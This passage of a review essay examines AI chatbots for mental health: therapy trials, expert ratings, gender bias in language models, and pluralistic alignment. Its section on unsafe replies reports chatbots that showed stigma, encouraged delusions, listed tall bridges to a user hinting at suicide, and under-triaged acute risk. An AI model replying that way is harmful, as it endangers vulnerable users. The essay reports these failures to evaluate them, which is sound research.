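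The disagreement among the three psychiatrists shows that expert approval can depend heavily on which experts were asked. With only three raters, all trained in the United States, the study can't show how much the profession as a whole disagrees. The choice of experts matters a great deal when a company wants to show that its chatbot is safe enough to release. It matters less when the same experts compare two systems, because a strict rater is strict with both. Jafari and colleagues still consider expert evaluation essential, but they recommend that researchers publish agreement figures, ask experts to state their clinical approach beforehand, and treat strong disagreement as a reason for human review.

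### Trials with patients

Trials that measure symptoms avoid part of this problem, because the result doesn't depend on a clinician's opinion of each reply. The best-known one tested Therabot, a chatbot that Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues built at Dartmouth. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes how the team randomly assigned 106 people to have access for four weeks and 104 to go without. All had depression, generalized anxiety or an eating disorder, or were at risk of one. After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19% among those with eating problems.

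These percentages describe change within the Therabot group, so they include improvement that would have happened anyway. Jacobson called the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but no one in the trial was assigned to a therapist. The researchers also supervised Therabot closely, reviewing its conversations and standing ready to step in if someone was in danger or the chatbot misbehaved. Heinz said at the time that no such system was "ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health, and Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the warning about using AI without clinicians' oversight.

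A larger trial did include human therapists. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot named Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, the Kai group's anxiety had fallen by 2.17 points more than the therapy group's and 2.15 points more than the waiting list's, on a scale from 0 to 21. Most of this advantage remained three months later, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

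The trial doesn't show that a chatbot can match good therapy. Kai's lead over the therapy group was almost the same as its lead over the waiting list, so group therapy seems to have done nothing for anxiety. That is surprising, because licensed psychologists led twelve weekly sessions of 90 minutes, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. The researchers also worked with the Kai.ai platform on the trial, according to Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips*, so it was not an independent test.

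Smaller trials have had less impressive results. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomized 185 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with no treatment, and they did not differ significantly from each other. In *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, a trial by the makers of the app Limbic Care, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024) found that people used the app far more than digital workbooks but benefited about equally from both. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* followed 76 patients waiting for therapy in London. Depression changed by almost the same amount with the chatbot Wysa as without it, though so many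 patients dropped out that the trial could easily have missed a benefit.

### Unsafe replies and missed risks

The case against AI therapists rests more on their worst conversations than on their average results. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) tested language models and commercial therapy chatbots against criteria drawn from guidelines for good therapy, and reported the results in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. The models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. Some replies encouraged delusions. When a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, some chatbots simply named the bridges. Newer and larger models were not reliably better.

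That study showed that such failures occur, but its test messages were chosen to expose them, so it can't show how often real users encounter them. The models it tested are also old by now. Moore and co-author Desmond Ong have since worked with Google on a study of how far training can reduce such failures. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, trained a small Gemini model to conduct the first interview with a psychiatric patient. The model practised on simulated patients, and an automatic grader rewarded it for accurate diagnosis, good communication and safety.

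To test it, 32 psychiatrists played patients in text conversations with the trained model and the untrained original. Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. They gave the trained model the higher score in 76.7% of the 60 matched pairs and rated its list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68.3% of cases, compared with 33.3% for the original. The trained model probably did better partly because it asked more questions, taking a median of 60 turns compared with the original's 8.

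The team also wrote 256 difficult cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. The original model under-triaged an acute risk, meaning it treated the danger as less urgent than it was, in 30.5% of them. Training cut this to 12.9%. Ordinary patients would presumably be easier, so these rates don't estimate how often the model would fail in a clinic. The test also had no human comparison. Psychiatrists are far from perfect at this task, and Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide only slightly better than chance.

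Still, Schmidgall and colleagues say that a clinician would need to directly oversee any clinical use, and that the remaining problems need work before a trial with real patients. In simulated interviews, the trained model left out at least one critical question 60.6% of the time. Omissions are especially hard for safety systems to handle, because a filter like those in HAILEY and the Mental Health America tool can block a harmful sentence but can't detect that the model never asked whether someone had a plan to kill themselves. The patient is unlikely to point out the missing question either.

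### Whether AI may stand in for a therapist

The best argument for letting AI counsel people directly starts with the shortage of providers, which Althoff also stresses. Jacobson says there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider in the United States. Insisting on a human in each conversation would leave most of them with nobody to talk to. Chatbots have outperformed no treatment in several randomized trials, and they are available in the middle of the night, when Therabot's users often turned to it. Many people find it easier to confide in software that won't judge them. Participants in the Therabot and Kai trials reported a bond with the chatbot similar to the one patients report with human therapists.

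Moore and colleagues reply that a therapeutic relationship requires a human being with an identity and something at stake. The trials count against this view if the bond matters because it helps people recover, since patients seem to benefit without a human therapist. But if the bond matters because someone has taken responsibility for the patient, a questionnaire about how the chatbot felt to use can't show whether anyone has.

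The safety objection is harder to answer, because these trials are too small to detect rare serious harms. ReachMD reports no serious adverse events among the 336 people assigned to Kai. The real rate may be far lower, but by a standard statistical rule, zero events in a group that size doesn't rule out a rate as high as about 1 in 110 (3 divided by 336). At that rate, a service with a million users would have nearly 9,000 serious events.

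Kai also had human backup. According to Reichman University, the system alerts a 24-hour support team when it detects signs of acute distress. In the two most favourable trials, therefore, the AI held the conversation while people watched for danger, which differs from both Althoff's AI-in-the-loop and a chatbot working alone. This is good evidence against requiring a human to write every message, at least for adults with moderate problems. It doesn't support removing humans altogether, and a support team can respond only to the emergencies that the system detects.

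In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Heinz also imagines a more modest role for a chatbot, guiding a patient through an assignment from a therapy session. This is close to what Althoff recommends, but it would help only people who already have a therapist.

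## Fitting models to different people's needs and values

A tool can work well on average and still serve some people badly. Arnaout and colleagues ask researchers to check for this. Sharma and colleagues had already done so in the Mental Health America study, where they broke down their results by age, gender, education, ethnicity and the kind of problem people wrote about.

| Group | Mean helpfulness of the reframe (out of 5) |
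|---|---|
| All users | 3.19 |
| Aged 17 or under | 2.87 |
| Men | 2.95 |
| Thoughts about loneliness | 2.74 |
| Thoughts about hopelessness | 2.66 |
| Thoughts about work | 3.54 |
| Thoughts about parenting | 3.69 |

The low scores for teenagers, loneliness and hopelessness are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each). The score for men is less certain (p = 0.016), because the team made about 200 comparisons and around ten would look significant by chance. Men's negative emotions also fell slightly more than women's (2.19 points against 1.92), so it isn't clear that the tool helped them less.

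People who wrote hopeless thoughts, such as "I will never be better", also had less relief, with a fall of 1.11 points compared with 1.89 for everyone. They may be harder to help by any method, and some users found the suggestions for complicated problems "superficial". The weaker result for hopelessness is the most worrying one, because hopelessness is a known warning sign for suicide and the tool is unsupervised.

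### Simpler suggestions for teenagers

Sharma and colleagues suspected that wording was part of the problem for teenagers, who wrote in simpler language than adults. They had GPT-3 rewrite its suggestions to be more casual and easy enough for a fifth-grader (about ten years old) to read, and showed the new versions to a random half of users.

Among 13- to 14-year-olds, helpfulness ratings were 14.4% higher with the simpler suggestions than without them (3.17 vs. 2.77). Among 15- to 17-year-olds, they were 15.6% higher (3.19 vs. 2.76). These increases brought both groups to roughly the average for all users. Adults' ratings did not change significantly.

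This is a simple fix with a good result, but the groups were small (148 and 174 people) and the rewriting changed difficulty and tone at the same time. The reported gains are in teenagers' opinions of the reframe, not in how much better they felt. Some adults wanted less casual language, and no doubt some teenagers would too, so letting people choose a style may work better than a rule based on age.

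### What models assume about men and women

The team says that men's lower ratings fit earlier evidence of bias in language models. That evidence comes from *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models* (2022), by Lin, Njoo and colleagues, including Althoff. They studied three models that fill in missing words. They gave each model sentences such as "____ has depression" and added up the probabilities of female words ("she", "mother", "Mary"), male words and words that don't specify a gender. The sentences covered eleven mental health conditions and, for comparison, eleven physical health problems.

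In the mental health sentences, the general-purpose model RoBERTa gave female words a probability of 32% and male words 19%. This 13-point gap was slightly wider in sentences about getting treatment, such as seeing a psychiatrist, and fell to 4 points in sentences about physical health. MentalRoBERTa, which had extra training on mental health posts from Reddit, had a gap of only 5 points. A third model, trained on medical notes, gave male words a slightly higher probability than female words for both kinds of illness, but mostly chose neutral words such as "patient".

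A gap like this may be accurate, because women do receive more mental health diagnoses than men. The concern is that many men with the same problems never get a diagnosis, and a model that has learned this pattern could help perpetuate it.

The researchers also turned a standard questionnaire about stigma into sentences with the person who has a mental illness left blank. All three models were more likely to fill the blank with a woman in sentences about helping the person and about not avoiding them. The team interprets this as a stereotype that men with a mental illness are helped less and avoided more. MentalRoBERTa also chose women more often in sentences about anger, blame and pity, so its extra training had reduced one bias but added others. These results may be partly because some models put women into any sentence about mental illness, whether kind or hostile. That can't fully explain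 them, because the model trained on medical notes otherwise leaned towards men.

Lin and colleagues warn against using their method to choose between models, and they did not test any application. Their results don't show that GPT-3 wrote worse reframes for men.

Tests of newer models have had mixed results. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of people with mental health conditions. The researchers, who work for the online therapy company BetterHelp, report that the person's race and gender did not affect the results. They also found much more stigma in the models' written reasoning than in their final answers, so checking only the answers can miss a bias.

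Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, swapped the gender in the care records of 617 older people and had models summarize both versions. Llama 3's summaries showed no gender difference. Gemma's summaries focused more on men's health problems, including mental health, and more often played down women's needs. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the 2022 study, so developers need to test the particular model and task they plan to use.

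### Three kinds of pluralism

People may also want different things from a model, even when it works equally well for all of them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which Althoff co-wrote with eleven others, argues that current training fits models to an average of human preferences and treats disagreement as noise. It defines three ways a model could do better.

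An invented example, which is not from the paper, shows the difference. Suppose someone asks, "Should I tell my boss about my depression?"

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Its answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Gives the case for telling the boss, for telling only human resources and for telling nobody |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective it has been given | For someone who puts privacy first, explains how to ask for time off without naming the illness |
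| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | If 60% of people would keep it private, recommends that in 60% of conversations |

The first kind takes its name from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating surveys but a poor basis for counselling, because the advice would depend on chance. According to the paper, a model of this kind would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

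The roadmap also proposes a way to be explicit about whose ratings count. If *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s rating of an answer and there are *n* people, the overall score is

score = ((1/*n*) × Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, the score is the ordinary average. As α grows, the lowest ratings count for more, until only the lowest one matters. At α = 1, where the formula is undefined, the score is the geometric mean. Suppose two groups rate one tool 4 and 2, and another tool 3 and 2.9. The first tool has the higher average, 3 to 2.95, but at α = 1 it scores lower, 2.83 to 2.95. A developer who reports only the average has chosen α = 0, perhaps without noticing. Simpler wording for teenagers avoids this dilemma because it doesn't make the tool worse for adults.

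### Whether training narrows the answers

Alignment training teaches a raw language model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Sorensen and colleagues tested how this affects the spread of answers by giving models multiple-choice questions on opinions and personality that large groups of people had also answered. They measured the mismatch between the models' answers and people's with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when a model gives each answer exactly as often as people do. The mismatch was larger after alignment in 23 of 24 comparisons. For one version of Llama 2 and respondents in the United States, it rose from 0.37 to 0.53.

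Later models show the same pattern. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues compared raw and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 in *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), which Althoff did not co-author. The instruction-trained versions matched the target spread of answers less well in 20 of 21 comparisons. They were also harder to steer. When given examples from a particular person or source, they predicted further answers less accurately in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurately in 7. In 20 of 21 cases, the team's alternative training method matched the spread at least as well as the raw models did, but the resulting models generally did worse than instruction-trained ones on standard tests of ability.

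This matters less for counselling than it first appears. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on health questions that divide people, such as whether to refuse a vaccine. Alignment made multiple-choice answers less varied in seven of the eight, but every model's written answers covered more of the relevant values after alignment. ChatGPT's coverage rose from 13% to 27%. Someone who asks for advice reads one written answer, so the range of values in that answer matters more to them than the variation across thousands of conversations. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar view, that ordinary alignment is compatible with Overton pluralism because longer answers tend to include several perspectives.

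Coverage was still low. The best result was 41%, from a model instructed to be pluralistic, and the measure favours longer answers. Such instructions worked better for all eight aligned models than a system that combined several specialised models. Using a version of Llama 2 trained for mental health made no significant difference.

These are old models, and VITAL covers health in general. Researchers have since used VITAL to test newer methods, including those in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) and *VISPA* (2026). *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives without help from other models.

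### When a user's values conflict with clinical advice

The roadmap to pluralistic alignment, which Althoff co-authored, discusses mental health briefly. It says that steering a model towards "therapeutic values" can help in mental health, and it mentions reframing negative thoughts as a possible use. It also lists rewriting text for specific audiences as a way to steer a model. It does not go on to take a position on counselling, and the studies of teenagers and of gender are separate papers.

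Rewriting a suggestion so that a fourteen-year-old can understand it meets a need that nobody disputes. But simpler words won't resolve a conflict of values, such as when a tool suggests "I should put my own needs first" to someone who believes that duty to parents comes first. "Therapeutic values" may not help either, because they belong to the profession and could be what the user rejects.

In such cases, the Mental Health America tool leaves the final wording to the user, which Sharma and colleagues describe as respect for people's values and choices. That works well when the worst outcome is an unhelpful sentence, but it doesn't settle how a chatbot should respond when someone asks it to support a dangerous choice.

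Clinicians already have to balance these demands. Moore and colleagues reviewed ten professional guidelines and therapy manuals for their study of AI therapists. Nine called for client-centred care, such as shared decisions, and seven called for redirecting clients when necessary, such as by challenging their thinking. Five warned against going along with delusions. In one of the team's test messages, the user claimed to be dead, and a commercial chatbot replied with sympathy for the user's feelings "after passing away". A model designed to adopt any perspective it is given would make the same mistake.

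The roadmap says that customization should stay within guardrails, that safety can rule out an otherwise reasonable answer, and that developers may forbid some perspectives. It also warns that presenting every view can create a false balance. It deliberately leaves open what the limits should be and whose values should set them. Letting clinicians decide would only partly settle this, given how much the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed.

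In many conflicts, a model can follow ordinary medical ethics. An adult who understands the risks may refuse a treatment, so the model should honestly explain the evidence and what clinicians recommend, then help with the option the person prefers. But if someone is in immediate danger or can't weigh the risks, the model should put safety first and bring in a human.

The hardest cases are those where an illness may have shaped the value itself. Suppose a person recovering from anorexia asks for help with a religious fast. The wish may come from faith, the eating disorder or both, and a model can't tell which from the message alone. The model should not plan the fast, but it could explain why fasting is dangerous for this person, mention that many religions exempt people who are ill, and suggest talking to both a clinician and a religious adviser. Under steerable pluralism, a model only has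 to reflect the user's perspective faithfully, which is possible only if that perspective is known. In therapy, working out what a person really values is often part of the treatment.
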